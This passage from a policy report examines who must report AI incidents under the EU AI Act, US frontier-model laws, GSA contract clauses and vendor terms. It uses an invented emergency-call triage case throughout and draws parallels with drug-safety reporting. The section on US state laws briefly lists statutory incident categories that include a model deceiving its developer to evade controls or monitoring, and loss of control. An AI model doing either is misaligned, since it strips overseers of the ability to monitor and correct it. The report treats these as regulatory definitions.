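The duties on model providers took effect first. Chapter V of the Act, which includes Article 55, has applied since 2 August 2025, according to the amended text in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. Providers of models already on the market by that date have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The provision on fines for providers of general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026.

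The duties on deployers and suppliers in Articles 25 and 26 do not apply yet, because the amendment postponed them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses on the Act's high-risk list, which includes emergency call systems, and from 2 August 2028 to AI that is, or is part of, a product such as a lift or toy. The European Union delayed the duties because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up their authorities.

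The start date of Articles 72 and 73 is less clear. They have formally applied since 2 August 2026, because the amendment did not postpone their chapter. But they cover only high-risk systems, and the amendment did postpone Article 6, which determines which systems are high-risk. So probably nobody has to report under Article 73 until December 2027. The amendment's machinery provisions fit this reading. They require the Commission to write equivalents of Articles 72 and 73 into the machinery rules by 2 August 2028, to match the start of the high-risk rules for AI in products. But the amendment does not explicitly say that reporting starts in December 2027, so a cautious system provider may prefer to have a reporting procedure ready earlier.

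The high-risk rules will not apply to a system placed on the market before the relevant date unless its design later changes significantly. According to the recitals, one lawful sale before that date also protects later sales of the same type and model. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. If the emergency service is a public authority and the integrator first sold its assistant in 2026, the two might owe no reports under these rules until 2030. Switching to a new underlying model could end the exemption earlier if it counts as a significant design change, but the amendment does not address that case.

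The Article 73 guidance was due by 2 August 2025, but the Commission published only a draft that September and took comments until 7 November. A limited search in December 2026 found no final version. The draft has gaps, including unfinished lists of examples, and it predates the postponement. Its 24-hour reading of "immediately" is useful for drafting a contract but is not a settled rule.

If the caller in the invented case had died in December 2026, the emergency service and the integrator would probably have had no duty to report the death under the AI Act. The model provider would have had one if its model carried systemic risk and it knew the model was involved. The provider's duty is already in force today, but the provider is the least likely of the three to hear about the death.

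### State laws and federal bills in the United States

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 apply to developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models. SB 53 covers any developer that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. All three laws require reports of "critical safety incidents" and define the term identically, according to Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. The definition has four categories:

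- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model's use of deception against its developer to evade controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

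Only the deception category can apply before anyone suffers harm. Arnold and Llerena object that a developer may have to investigate to establish whether a model deceived it or whether catastrophic risk increased, even though reporting is meant to bring such information to light. They also note that the laws require little more than a date and a brief summary. They want lower reporting thresholds and agencies with the power to ask for more detail.

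California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority, such as the police. *New York RAISE Act* (2026), from the payments news site The Paypers, reports that the New York law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue 72 hours to report. The Illinois law also takes effect at the start of 2027. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), from the law firm Morrison Foerster, reports that the Illinois law will require large developers to commission annual independent audits from 2028.

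The emergency call would probably not count as a critical safety incident. The patient died, but nobody stole the model's weights or lost control of the model, and a single misjudged call is far below the catastrophic threshold. These laws also require only the developer to report. They would not require an integrator or deployer that saw signs of a critical safety incident to tell the developer.

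A bill in Congress would replace the state reporting rules. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026 with four co-sponsors from both parties. It would require developers above the 10²⁶ threshold to report critical safety incidents to the Department of Commerce within 72 hours. The discussion draft it grew out of, the Great American AI Act, allowed 15 days. Three of the bill's four categories of critical safety incident require no harm: unauthorised access to model weights, loss of control, and deception of the developer. States could still regulate companies that deploy AI. The bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before the next Congress begins on 3 January 2027.

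### Who must tell whom

| Who must tell | Whom | Trigger | By when | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployer of a high-risk system | System provider, then importer or distributor and market surveillance authority | Serious incident | Immediately (24 hours in the draft guidance) | From 2 December 2027 for listed uses, 2 August 2028 for AI in products |
| Deployer of a high-risk system | System provider or distributor, and market surveillance authority | Reason to think the system presents a risk | Without undue delay | Same dates |
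| System provider | Market surveillance authority, or the AI Office in some cases | Serious incident | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | Formally since 2 August 2026, but probably without effect until the dates above |
| Provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk | AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities | Serious incident | Without undue delay (2 to 15 days under the Code) | In force since 2 August 2025 |
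| Frontier developer | California Office of Emergency Services | Critical safety incident | 15 days | In force since January 2026 |
| Frontier developer | State authorities in New York and Illinois | Critical safety incident | 72 hours in New York | From the start of 2027 |
| Integrator | Model provider | No general duty | Only as agreed by contract | No general duty planned in the AI Act |

### The missing duty to tell the model provider

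Once the high-risk rules apply, the emergency service will have to tell the integrator about the death, and the integrator will have to tell the authority. Nothing in these articles requires the integrator to tell the company that made the model. Article 26(5) does not include the maker of the underlying model among the parties a deployer must inform, and Article 73 requires reports only to authorities. Under Article 20, a system provider that corrects or withdraws a product because it breaches the Act must inform distributors and, where applicable, deployers, importers and its authorised representative, but it need not inform its suppliers.

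Article 25(4) covers suppliers, but mainly requires them to help the system provider. The provider of a high-risk system and any third party that supplies a model or component for it must sign a written agreement. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other assistance that the system provider needs to comply with the Act. The 2026 amendment added AI models by name to the list of supplies covered. It also made breaches of this duty punishable by fines. For most companies, the maximum is the larger of €15 million and 3% of a year's global turnover. Suppliers of free, open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model.

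This agreement will probably produce incident reports in some cases, because the integrator has to investigate a serious incident and may need the model provider's help, which requires explaining what went wrong. But an integrator that blames its own prompt has no reason to ask for help, even if the real cause is a model update that is also affecting other customers. And an integrator that does ask can put a technical question about symptom scores without mentioning that someone died.

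The other rules on model providers do not close the gap. Article 53 requires model providers to give integrators documentation about the model, so the information flows from provider to integrator. Article 89 allows downstream providers to complain to the AI Office if they think a model provider has broken the rules, but does not require them to. Commitment 9 of the Code requires signatories to make reporting easier for integrators, but does not bind companies that have not signed.

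The model provider could also learn of a serious incident through the authorities. A national authority that receives a serious incident report must immediately notify the Commission, whose AI Office supervises general-purpose models. The AI Office could then question the model provider, but Article 73 does not require the AI Office to pass the report on. Near misses would not reach the model provider this way, because the process begins only after a serious incident.

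The EU has written such a duty into its cybersecurity law. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, a manufacturer that finds a vulnerability in a component of its product must report it to the company or person that makes or maintains the component. This rule was due to apply from December 2027 and will cover some AI products. It would apply to a flaw that let an attacker manipulate the assistant's rankings, but not to a model that simply underestimates how urgent a symptom is, because that is not a security vulnerability.

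For most model faults, the integrator has to tell the model provider only if a contract says so. The agreement that Article 25(4) will require the parties to sign is a natural place for this term. The Act allows the AI Office to recommend voluntary model terms for these agreements, which could include a duty for each party to report to the other. In the emergency call case, the cloud reseller would also have to agree to pass the reports on.

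## What current AI contracts say about incidents

OpenAI's and Anthropic's standard contracts require a customer to tell the provider if someone breaks into its account, and require the provider to tell the customer if personal data leaks. But if a model's output injures someone, or an AI agent (a model that takes actions such as making purchases) causes a loss, the customer can choose whether to tell the provider. Google, Microsoft and Amazon sell access to models on their own terms, so these contracts do not establish an industry norm.

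### The documents and their dates

A business that buys access to a model agrees to several documents at once. OpenAI's main one is the Services Agreement, and OpenAI has since replaced the May 2025 version. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) add rules for particular products and override the main agreement if the two conflict. A separate addendum (OpenAI, 2025) covers personal data. Anthropic's equivalents are its *Commercial Terms of Service*, *Usage Policy* and *Data Processing Addendum*.

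The newer version of OpenAI's main agreement is dated 1 December 2025, according to ConductAtlas (2026), a website that tracks changes to companies' terms. ConductAtlas also recorded changes to five sentences in June 2026, so the current wording may differ from that of May 2025.

| Document | Version |
|---|---|
| OpenAI Services Agreement | May 2025, since replaced |
| OpenAI Service terms | Updated 13 November 2026 |
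| OpenAI Data Processing Addendum | In effect since 1 January 2026 |
| Anthropic Commercial Terms of Service | In effect since 17 June 2025, according to ConductAtlas |
| Anthropic Usage Policy | In effect since 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas |
| Anthropic Data Processing Addendum | Undated |

### Compromised accounts and data breaches

Under the May 2025 agreement, a customer must "promptly notify" OpenAI once it becomes aware of unauthorised access to its account or to the services. Anthropic requires notice slightly earlier, as soon as the customer believes someone has compromised its account. Its clause also covers attacks meant to overwhelm the service with traffic. Neither contract sets a deadline in hours.

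A customer that fails to give a required notice breaches the contract. Under both agreements, the provider may then terminate if the breach is material and the customer does not remedy it within 30 days. A customer could probably remedy a missed notice by sending it late, so the threat of termination is a weak deterrent against a single lapse. Anthropic may also suspend access without waiting 30 days if it reasonably believes its services are at risk.

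Notice of a personal data breach goes in the opposite direction, from provider to customer. Anthropic promises it within 48 hours of becoming aware of the breach. OpenAI promises it "without undue delay" and sets no limit in hours.

Neither duty would apply to the emergency call, because nobody broke into the integrator's account and no data leaked. The assistant ran normally but gave the caller the wrong rank.

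### Harm from outputs and agents

Anthropic asks users to notify it, by email or with the thumbs-down button in the product, if they believe an output is "potentially inaccurate, biased, or harmful". Anthropic sets no deadline for these reports, does not specify what they should contain, and does not promise a reply. Under its Commercial Terms, the customer gives feedback about the services "in its sole discretion", which is consistent with these reports being voluntary.

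OpenAI's Service terms are narrower on this point. Users "can report" customised versions of ChatGPT, and agents that businesses run inside it, that violate OpenAI's usage policies. A product can cause harm without violating those policies, as the emergency assistant may have done.

Under OpenAI's November 2026 Service terms, the customer is responsible for what an agent does and must give it clear instructions, set appropriate limits and review its actions. If an agent makes a payment error, the customer must "promptly raise" it with the bank or payment provider. This is a binding duty to report an AI agent's mistake, but it does not require the customer to tell OpenAI. If the same fault caused wrong payments at 50 companies, all 50 could comply without telling OpenAI. Anthropic's Usage Policy likewise makes users responsible for the actions of the agents they build or deploy.

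| Event | Who tells whom | OpenAI | Anthropic | If nobody gives notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compromised account | Customer tells provider | Promptly (May 2025 version) | Promptly | Provider may terminate for a material breach that the customer does not put right |
| Personal data breach | Provider tells customer | Without undue delay | Within 48 hours | Breach of contract and a possible fine under data protection law |
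| Harm from model output | Customer may tell provider | Users "can report" products that violate policy | "Please notify us" | No stated consequence |

Some binding terms come close to a duty to report harm. Anthropic's Commercial Terms require customers to cooperate with reasonable requests for information that support compliance with its Usage Policy. Anthropic could use this term to ask an integrator about a death, but it would first have to learn of the incident some other way.

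A lawsuit can also trigger a notice. Both companies' terms contain indemnities, which are promises to cover another party's costs if a third party sues. A party relying on an indemnity must promptly notify the other side of the claim. Anthropic's indemnity for customers covers only intellectual property claims, so if the caller's family sued the integrator over the death, the integrator could not pass the claim to Anthropic and would have no duty under this clause to mention the lawsuit. If the family sued the model provider instead, the provider might notify the integrator to seek indemnity. Under the May 2025 agreement, for example, customers indemnify OpenAI against claims related to the applications they build. The notice would then go to the company that already knew about the death, possibly months or years afterwards.

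The Usage Policy is aimed more at preventing harm than at reporting it. It sets extra requirements for high-risk uses, including interpreting a person's symptoms for triage and "setting triage or waitlist priority". A qualified person must review the model's recommendation before anyone acts on it, and the affected person must be told that AI was involved. An emergency assistant built on Claude, Anthropic's model, would probably violate the review requirement if it reordered the queue before anyone had checked the ranking. The integrator would have to fix that, but the policy doesn't require it to tell Anthropic that someone died as a result. Anthropic may suspend customers that violate the policy, which gives the integrator a reason not to report the incident.

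Both companies make the customer responsible for judging whether outputs suit its purpose. Their contracts treat a bad output mainly as the customer's problem, which may explain why they have not made harm reports compulsory. This arrangement works reasonably well for faults in the customer's own prompt but badly for faults in the model, which no single customer can fix and which other customers may share.

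### The data breach clause as a precedent

The clause on personal data breaches is the closest existing precedent in software contracts for a duty to report AI harm. It is based on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law. Under the GDPR, a controller decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor handles it on the controller's behalf. In the emergency call case, the emergency service would probably be the controller and the integrator its processor. The model provider would be a further processor working for the integrator.

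Article 33(2) of the GDPR requires a processor to notify the controller "without undue delay" after becoming aware of a personal data breach. Under Article 33(1), the controller must notify the data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware, where feasible, unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. It may supply the details in stages. A company that breaks these rules risks a fine of up to €10 million or 2% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

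The law leaves the contract to fill in the practical details. OpenAI's addendum mostly repeats the statutory wording, while Anthropic goes further by setting the 48-hour limit. Anthropic also undertakes to investigate the breach and to describe, where reasonably possible:

- the kinds and approximate numbers of people and records affected
- the likely consequences
- the measures it has taken or proposes to take

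Under the addendum, a notice is not an acknowledgement of fault. US drug rules treat adverse event reports in much the same way. Customers may audit Anthropic's compliance at their own expense, normally no more than once a year.

Both providers must also impose similar data protection obligations on the companies that process data for them, and both remain liable to the customer for those companies' failures, within the contract's limits. OpenAI's duty to notify expressly covers breaches at these companies. Integrators can accept similar liability to their own customers. BRYTER, a software company whose product can use Claude, does so in its *Addendum Claude* if Anthropic fails to meet its data protection obligations. BRYTER therefore has a reason to make sure that Anthropic keeps it informed.

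An AI clause could keep much of this structure. The emergency service would notify the integrator, and the integrator would notify the model provider through the reseller. Each would have to give notice without undue delay after first suspecting that the product contributed to harm. The first notice could be incomplete and would not count as an admission of fault. Each company would have to include the same duty in its contract with the next one.

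The analogy has limits. When a provider suffers a data breach, it usually has the evidence in its own systems, and the customer needs the information to meet a legal deadline. After the emergency call, the provider needs evidence that the customer's side holds. The duty to report would therefore fall on the party that pays for the service, which may see little benefit in the extra work. The same problem arises with distributors in drug agreements, but there the licence holder must answer to an authority and so has a strong reason to insist on reporting.

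The triggering event is also harder to define for a safety incident than for a data breach. Anthropic's addendum covers breaches of its security that lead to the loss, alteration or disclosure of personal data. Engineers can often establish from system records whether such a breach happened, but not whether a low rank contributed to a death.

The biggest difference is that a processor must notify the controller of a breach under Article 33(2) of the GDPR, even if their contract omits the duty. The controller also has its own deadline to meet, so both sides expect to see a notification clause. An integrator generally owes the model provider no such legal duty, so when a customer proposes a similar clause, the provider's lawyers may never have seen one.

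### Model clauses and the US procurement clause

Buyers who want to add a reporting duty can start from published clauses. In Europe, these include the model clauses for public buyers of AI and the sample clauses from the Society for Computers & Law. Both are voluntary and bind a supplier only if the parties put them into a contract.

The US General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges contracts that federal agencies use to buy goods and services, has written its own clause for AI contracts. The first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would have required officials to insert the clause in every GSA contract for AI. The contractor or its AI supplier would have had to notify the government within 72 hours of discovering any "confirmed or suspected incident", then send daily updates until it was resolved. The notice would have had to describe the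 incident, the data potentially affected, the steps taken so far, the timeline for a full resolution and measures to prevent a repeat. The companies would also have had to preserve the relevant logs.

This duty is more demanding than anything in the two vendors' standard terms, and it also covers suspected incidents. But the draft took its definition of "incident" from federal information security law, which mainly concerns threats to the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information and computer systems. If a federal agency had used the emergency assistant, the definition would probably not have covered the low ranking, because the system was secure and available when it made the mistake.

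Other parts of the draft were closer to safety reporting. Contractors had to notify the government within seven days of identifying a change to the AI service that materially weakened its safety guardrails or increased bias in its outputs. They also had to make reasonable efforts to give the government access to a new model alongside the old one, for at least 30 days for a major version and 15 days for a minor one. An agency could have used that time to run old emergency calls through both models and compare the rankings.

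The draft also required a channel through which agencies could "report operational concerns without requiring incident classification". A call-taker's supervisor could have used it to report an odd ranking that harmed nobody. But agencies had no duty to use the channel, and the contractor had no deadline for responding. The parties to an individual order could change the draft's terms on model updates, but not those on incident reporting.

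GSA published a revised proposal on 17 June 2026 and renamed the clause to refer to safeguarding data within large language models. Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes a 72-hour duty to report incidents that affect the handling of government data. Contractors would also have had 72 hours to report any known failure to comply with the clause. The new wording moved the incident duty further towards data protection and away from harm caused by outputs.

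The revision was more useful for tracing who supplied what. It distinguished between the developer of a language model, the operator of the system, the integrator and the service provider. The contractor had to disclose every model it used and the company in each role, within 120 days of starting work unless the contract set another date. An emergency service with such a list would at least know which company made the model behind its assistant.

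*GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026) explains that the requirements would have to "flow down" the whole supply chain, with each company passing them to its own suppliers, including companies that might have no contract with the government. GSA seemed unsure whether this would work, since it asked the public whether contractors understood how to implement these terms.

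Flow-down duties are hardest to apply to open-weight models. PSC (2026), a trade association for government contractors, called them unworkable for developers of such models. The objection is strong because an integrator that downloads the model's files may have no negotiated contract in which to put a reporting duty. Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia also objected that the revised clause might exclude open-source AI (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*).

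GSA issued the final clause around 1 October 2026 as a "deviation", which lets it depart from the standard procurement rules before formal rulemaking (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* (Robles, 2026) reports that the clause took effect on 19 October with some changes that industry groups had requested. The 72-hour deadlines come from the drafts, so a company should check the final text before relying on them.

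### Who can change the standard terms

Most small customers accept a provider's terms as written. Under the May 2025 agreement, a customer could accept by clicking "I agree" or by using the services. Any terms in the customer's own purchase order were "null and void". Anthropic may update its Commercial Terms on 30 days' notice, but any other change needs both parties' signatures.

Larger customers can negotiate terms that override the standard form. In the May 2025 agreement, the order form took precedence over every other document, so a customer with enough leverage could add a reporting duty there. Order forms signed by both parties were also largely protected from later changes to OpenAI's terms, except those needed to comply with the law. Companies rarely publish their order forms, and some may already contain duties to report harm.

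A customer's legal status can affect its contract terms as much as its size does. The public school addendum to Anthropic's *U.S. K-12 Terms of Service* requires the school's written agreement to a material change during an order and adapts several terms to state law. The account and data breach duties are the same as in Anthropic's ordinary business terms, and the version that Carahsoft publishes for US federal buyers has the same account duty. Anthropic's Usage Policy also allows contracts to tailor its restrictions to certain government customers.

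GSA has far more leverage than a school. Its March draft clause would have overridden any conflicting commercial terms of both the contractor and the AI supplier. Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, recommends that private buyers combine, as the final clause does, advance notice of model changes, access to the new model and tests that the buyer runs itself, but cautions them not to assume that they have GSA's bargaining power.

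In the emergency call case, bargaining power differs between contracts. The emergency service is a public buyer and can make incident reporting a condition of its tender, which a small software company would probably accept. The integrator has less power when it buys access to the model. Because it buys through a reseller, its order form may be with the reseller alone. Under the May 2025 agreement, for example, the order form for such a purchase was between the customer and the reseller. A reporting term that the integrator negotiated in that form would not by itself oblige the model provider to receive or answer a report.

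The provider could create the duty to report much more easily than its customers could. Anthropic's Usage Policy already applies to customers who use Claude through cloud companies and resellers, and to the end users of products built on it. If Anthropic replaced "please notify us" with a requirement to report serious harm, the duty would cover much of the supply chain without separate negotiations. Public schools, however, could keep their existing terms until they renewed, and other customers with negotiated contracts might have similar protection.

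## Collecting and triaging reports

A contract that obliges customers to report harm also has to settle what counts as a report. Drug companies use a short test. Under the European Medicines Agency's *ICH E2D(R1) Guideline on post-approval safety data* (2025), a company can submit a case to an authority only if it has four elements:

- an identifiable reporter
- an identifiable patient
- at least one suspect medicine
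- at least one suspected reaction, or another reportable event such as a medication error

ICH is the international body where regulators and the drug industry agree on common standards. The guideline took effect in the EU on 18 March 2026. EMA plans to revise its own guidance to match and wants companies to follow the ICH text until then.

A patient or reporter is "identifiable" if the company knows that a real person exists, even without a name. An age group or sex is enough for the patient, and a job title is enough for the reporter. A letter saying that 20 patients felt unwell is not yet a case, because the company cannot link the reaction to a particular patient. If an element is missing, the company keeps the information it has and tries to obtain the rest.

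Near misses are an exception. Some countries require a report even if a nurse notices a wrong dose before the patient takes it, and that report doesn't have to include a patient.

### An AI case report, field by field

The closest published example for AI is a reporting template by Sidhu and colleagues, who designed it for reports to an outside body. It requires the reporter's name and role, the model's name and version, the people or things affected, the type of harm and the suspected contributing factors. The reporter marks each date or number as known, estimated or unknown.

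Requiring the model version could block a report in the emergency call case, because the emergency service is the only party that knows about the death and may not know which model its assistant runs on. A contract can avoid this by requiring from each party only the information it can supply. The fields below adapt the drug test and do not come from a published contract.

| Field | Enough for a first report | Who can complete it | Possible obstacles |
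|---|---|---|---|
| Reporter | A real person's role and organisation | Whoever noticed the event | Staff confidentiality |
| Affected person or system | A sign that a specific person or system was affected (not needed for a near miss) | Emergency service | Privacy law and medical confidentiality |
| Model version and configuration | The product's name and the time of use | Integrator, reseller and model provider | Trade secrets |
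| Event | What the product did and what happened next | Emergency service for the outcome, integrator for the output | Records that nobody has matched |
| Preserved logs | A list of the records that exist and who has frozen them | Each party, for its own records | Zero retention and automatic deletion |

Drug rules distinguish the reporter, who supplies the facts, from the companies that pass them on. Under the European Medicines Agency's ICH guideline, companies should keep the reporter's own words and clearly label their own evaluations. This matters more in a chain of four organisations, where a call-taker's remark that "the software put her at the bottom" could otherwise reach the model provider as a customer's query about prioritisation. Reports from relatives, lawsuits and the press also count under the guideline, so a complaint from the caller's family should count here too.

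An integrator also needs to know where to send the report. Sidhu and colleagues reviewed the published safety frameworks of 11 AI developers and found an explicit reporting channel in six. Other developers may have channels that their frameworks don't mention, but an integrator should make sure the contract includes a named contact.

**Affected person or system.** According to Sidhu and colleagues, the European Commission's form is limited to affected users, while the OECD's framework covers a wider range of people. In the emergency call case, the user was the call-taker, who was not harmed, so the field has to cover anyone the product affected, including the patient. If an AI agent deletes a hospital's appointment records, the field would list the hospital and its database.

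The integrator should record the exact model version identifier with every answer, along with the prompt, the settings and any connected tools. The model's commercial name may not identify the version, because a provider may move the name to a newer version while customers keep using it. The nearest drug parallel is the batch number of a biological medicine, such as a vaccine. Under the European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module VI* (2014, since replaced), companies should take all appropriate measures to identify both the product's name and its batch.

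**Event.** The definitions that Sidhu and colleagues compare differ in how much a reporter has to establish. The AI Incident Database accepts "alleged" harm in which an AI system "is implicated", while the OECD requires that the system "leads to" harm. The AIAAIC Repository counts only events that become public, which would exclude a failure known only to the companies involved. A contract needs a definition close to the AI Incident Database's, because the purpose of a report is to start an investigation.

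The event field should contain only what people observed: the assistant ranked the call as low priority, the caller waited, and the caller died. In the template by Sidhu and colleagues, causal explanations go in a separate field rather than in this description. An investigator can then reject the reporter's theory and still rely on the facts.

The first report should list the preserved logs but need not include them. A report without logs should still be valid, because otherwise a party could avoid the process by deleting its records.

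### What privacy, trade secrets and zero retention keep out

A recording of an emergency call contains health information, which the GDPR protects more strictly than ordinary personal data. The GDPR does not cover people who have died, but national law may, and the recording also contains the call-taker's voice. The emergency service may therefore be unable to send it to a software company, let alone to a model provider in another country. It could send a transcript without names, or let the integrator's investigator listen on its premises.

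Removing names only partly protects privacy. Sidhu and colleagues cite research in which attackers recovered sensitive information from data that organisations had anonymised or pooled. They also acknowledge that their own recommendations conflict directly, since an organisation that keeps less personal data has less detail for tracing a failure. The drug-reporting test for an identifiable patient helps because it requires little detail. "A woman in her sixties" is enough for a case report, and the emergency service can keep the link to her full record.

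Trade secrets may limit what each party is willing to disclose in the middle of the report. The integrator may have spent months refining its prompt and fear that the model provider will use it to build a competing product. The provider may refuse to describe how it trained the model or what it changed in an update. Neither has to disclose everything. The provider can confirm that it changed the model on a given date without explaining how, and the integrator can run the provider's suggested tests on its own prompt and return the results. If they still don't trust each other, an independent expert can examine both sets of records under a duty of confidence.

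Zero retention, a setting some model providers offer business customers, is harder to work around. With it on, the provider stores neither the text it receives nor the model's answer once it has replied. An emergency service has good reason to want this because callers describe their illnesses. But after a death, the provider cannot look up the exchange, even if the service then switches the setting off.

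The integrator's log is then the only record of what the model received and answered. If the integrator has also deleted its log, investigators can replay the recording through the product, but a language model can give different answers to the same input. They would learn how the assistant tends to handle such a call, but could not be sure what it did that evening.

A contract can allow zero retention at the model provider if the integrator keeps its own log for a fixed period. As the emergency service's data processor, the integrator may keep that log only on the service's instructions, so the contract should give the instruction in advance. The contract must also permit the integrator to send the provider the text of a single exchange when it reports an incident, because the report would otherwise breach the confidentiality that zero retention was meant to protect.

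For the same reason, the form should include "withheld" as an option alongside "known", "estimated" and "unknown", and anyone who selects it should give the legal or commercial reason. The recipient can then ask for another version of the evidence instead of assuming that none exists.

### Freezing the evidence

The AI Act's future ban on altering a system before informing the authorities would also cover disabling monitoring tools and overwriting training data, according to the European Commission's draft guidance. The law firm Latham & Watkins recommends that companies plan how to preserve evidence as part of their incident procedures, in the Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025) client alert. A contract has to extend the freeze to the parties that this duty does not bind:

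- The emergency service keeps all its records of the call, from the recording to the ambulance log, and the staffing record.
- The integrator keeps its product log of the call, the output of any connected tool, the code that turned the answer into a rank, and the dates of recent changes.
- The reseller keeps the record of which model version handled the request, and where.
- The model provider keeps that version in a form it can run again, with its safety filters and settings, the history of changes, and any text it has retained.

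The provider's task is the most expensive. It has to store the old version's files and the software that runs them, and be able to start the model for a test, but it can stop selling that version. A provider with thousands of customers will want to limit this duty, for example to serious cases and only until each case closes.

Some records could disappear before anyone has completed a report. The first party to suspect a problem could therefore send a preservation notice first, with only the product's name, the time of the call and a reference number. The integrator would match the time to its own request identifier and pass that identifier to the reseller and the provider, who could preserve their records without learning anything about the caller.

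Frozen records also need protection from later editing. Sidhu and colleagues recommend restricting access, recording who opens the logs and using formats that make unauthorised changes detectable. They also recommend preserving organisational records, such as approvals, safeguards and changes to operating procedures. If a manager at the emergency service had emailed call-takers the week before, telling them to trust the assistant's ranking, that email could matter as much as the model's answer.

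To preserve evidence without leaving a dangerous product in use, the integrator can copy the product's full state and then switch the ranking off. Where the AI Act's restriction applies, the integrator should tell the authority before changing anything relevant to the cause.

### How serious was it?

Triage starts with seriousness, because the seriousness of the harm determines which deadline applies. In drug safety, a serious event is one that causes death, threatens life, requires or prolongs a hospital stay, causes lasting or significant disability, or is a birth defect. Other events can be classed as serious on medical judgement. *Medical evaluation and Brighton case definitions* (Hartmann, 2021), a set of training slides for vaccine makers, distinguishes "serious" from "severe". Severity describes only how intense an event was, so a severe headache is usually not a serious event.

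Reports of AI errors also need to distinguish the size of an error from the seriousness of its outcome. If an assistant that ranks emergency calls puts a heart attack below a lost cat, the error is extreme, but the event is not serious if the call-taker corrects it at once. Ranking a heart attack one place too low is a small error, but the event is serious if the patient dies as a result.

The drug definition works less well for near misses. Under the European Medicines Agency's ICH guideline, an event is life-threatening only if the patient was at risk of death at the time, not if it might have caused death had it been more severe. But when an assistant ranks an emergency call wrongly, whether anyone gets hurt may depend on luck. An AI agreement could add a second grade for potential harm, based on what would probably have happened if nobody had caught the error. The integrator could then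 investigate a near miss on an emergency line before a harmless mistake in a meeting summary.

### Was it expected?

A drug reaction is expected if the product's labelling already describes it. Companies report events that are both serious and unexpected to the authorities fastest, and follow up on them first, because they may reveal a risk that doctors do not know about.

AI products have no label of this kind. The nearest equivalents are the integrator's instructions and technical documentation, and the documentation supplied with the model. The European Commission's draft guidance already uses technical documentation as a standard, counting a system as malfunctioning if it falls short of the performance stated there.

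A vague warning could make this test useless. If the manual says that "AI can make mistakes", the integrator could call every failure expected. The ICH guideline contains four rules that would prevent this if the parties adapted them:

- An event is unexpected if it differs from the labelling in nature, severity or specificity.
- A death is unexpected unless the labelling says that the reaction can be fatal.
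- A warning about a whole class of medicines does not automatically make an event expected for one of them.
- If the company is unsure, it treats the event as unexpected.

If the assistant's manual warns that background noise reduces accuracy, ranking a noisy call slightly too low would be an expected error. A death after a noisy call would still be unexpected, because the manual does not mention that outcome. A general statement that language models misjudge symptoms is a class warning and would not make that error expected in this product.

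The emergency service shouldn't have to make this judgement. It would pass every serious event to the integrator, as a US distributor passes them on under the 5-day option, and the integrator would compare the event with the documentation. Serious events should reach the model provider even if they are expected, because the integrator's manual may describe a weakness the provider doesn't know about.

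### What caused it?

Drug rules set a low threshold for reporting a suspected link between a drug and an adverse event. If a doctor or patient reports an event unprompted, the rules treat the report as implying a suspected link, even if the reporter gives no view on the cause. Reports that a company gathers through an organised programme, such as a study, need an assessment first, and go forward if either the reporter or the company sees at least a reasonable possibility of a link.

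An AI agreement could make a similar distinction. A call-taker's report would count as a suspicion straight away. A person would first assess any alert from automated log monitoring, because no one has suspected anything yet and such tools can produce thousands of alerts.

Finding the cause is usually harder for an AI product than for a pill. A pill has a fixed composition, and investigators mainly need to determine whether it caused the reaction. The assistant combines a model, a prompt, a speech recognition tool and a screen, and a person decides what to do with the result. Any of these could have failed, alone or together with another. Investigators also need to determine whether the low rank delayed the ambulance and whether an earlier ambulance would have saved the caller.

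With software, investigators can repeat the fatal call, a kind of test that medicine does not allow. Suppose they run the saved transcript 100 times on each version of the model, and the old version ranks the call too low in 3 runs while the new one does so in 40. The update is then a likely cause. If both versions fail equally often, investigators can change the prompt or replace the machine's transcript with one a person typed from the recording.

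The result may still implicate more than one company. The new version might fail only with this integrator's prompt, which had worked well for a year. The provider could say that the prompt was badly written, and the integrator could say that the update broke a working product. Both descriptions fit the evidence, so the case report should name the combination of the new version and the prompt. Whether the caller would have survived is a question for doctors, because repeated runs cannot answer it.

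The European Commission's draft guidance accepts indirect causes. It treats a malfunction as a cause if the harm would not have occurred, or probably would not have occurred, without it. In one example, similar to the emergency call, a system wrongly classifies a patient as low risk, and a doctor then misses a condition that would otherwise have been easy to find. Latham & Watkins read the examples as a sign that the Commission wants a broad reporting duty.

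However, the draft would exclude incidents that result from wrong and unexpected use or from unexpected user errors, which could undo some of this breadth. An integrator could argue that the call-taker's failure to notice the caller's distress was unexpected. But people often rely too heavily on automated advice, and a badly designed screen can encourage them to do so. The investigation should determine whether the call-taker's error was foreseeable, so a contract should leave this exception out of its test for reporting, even if the final guidance keeps it.

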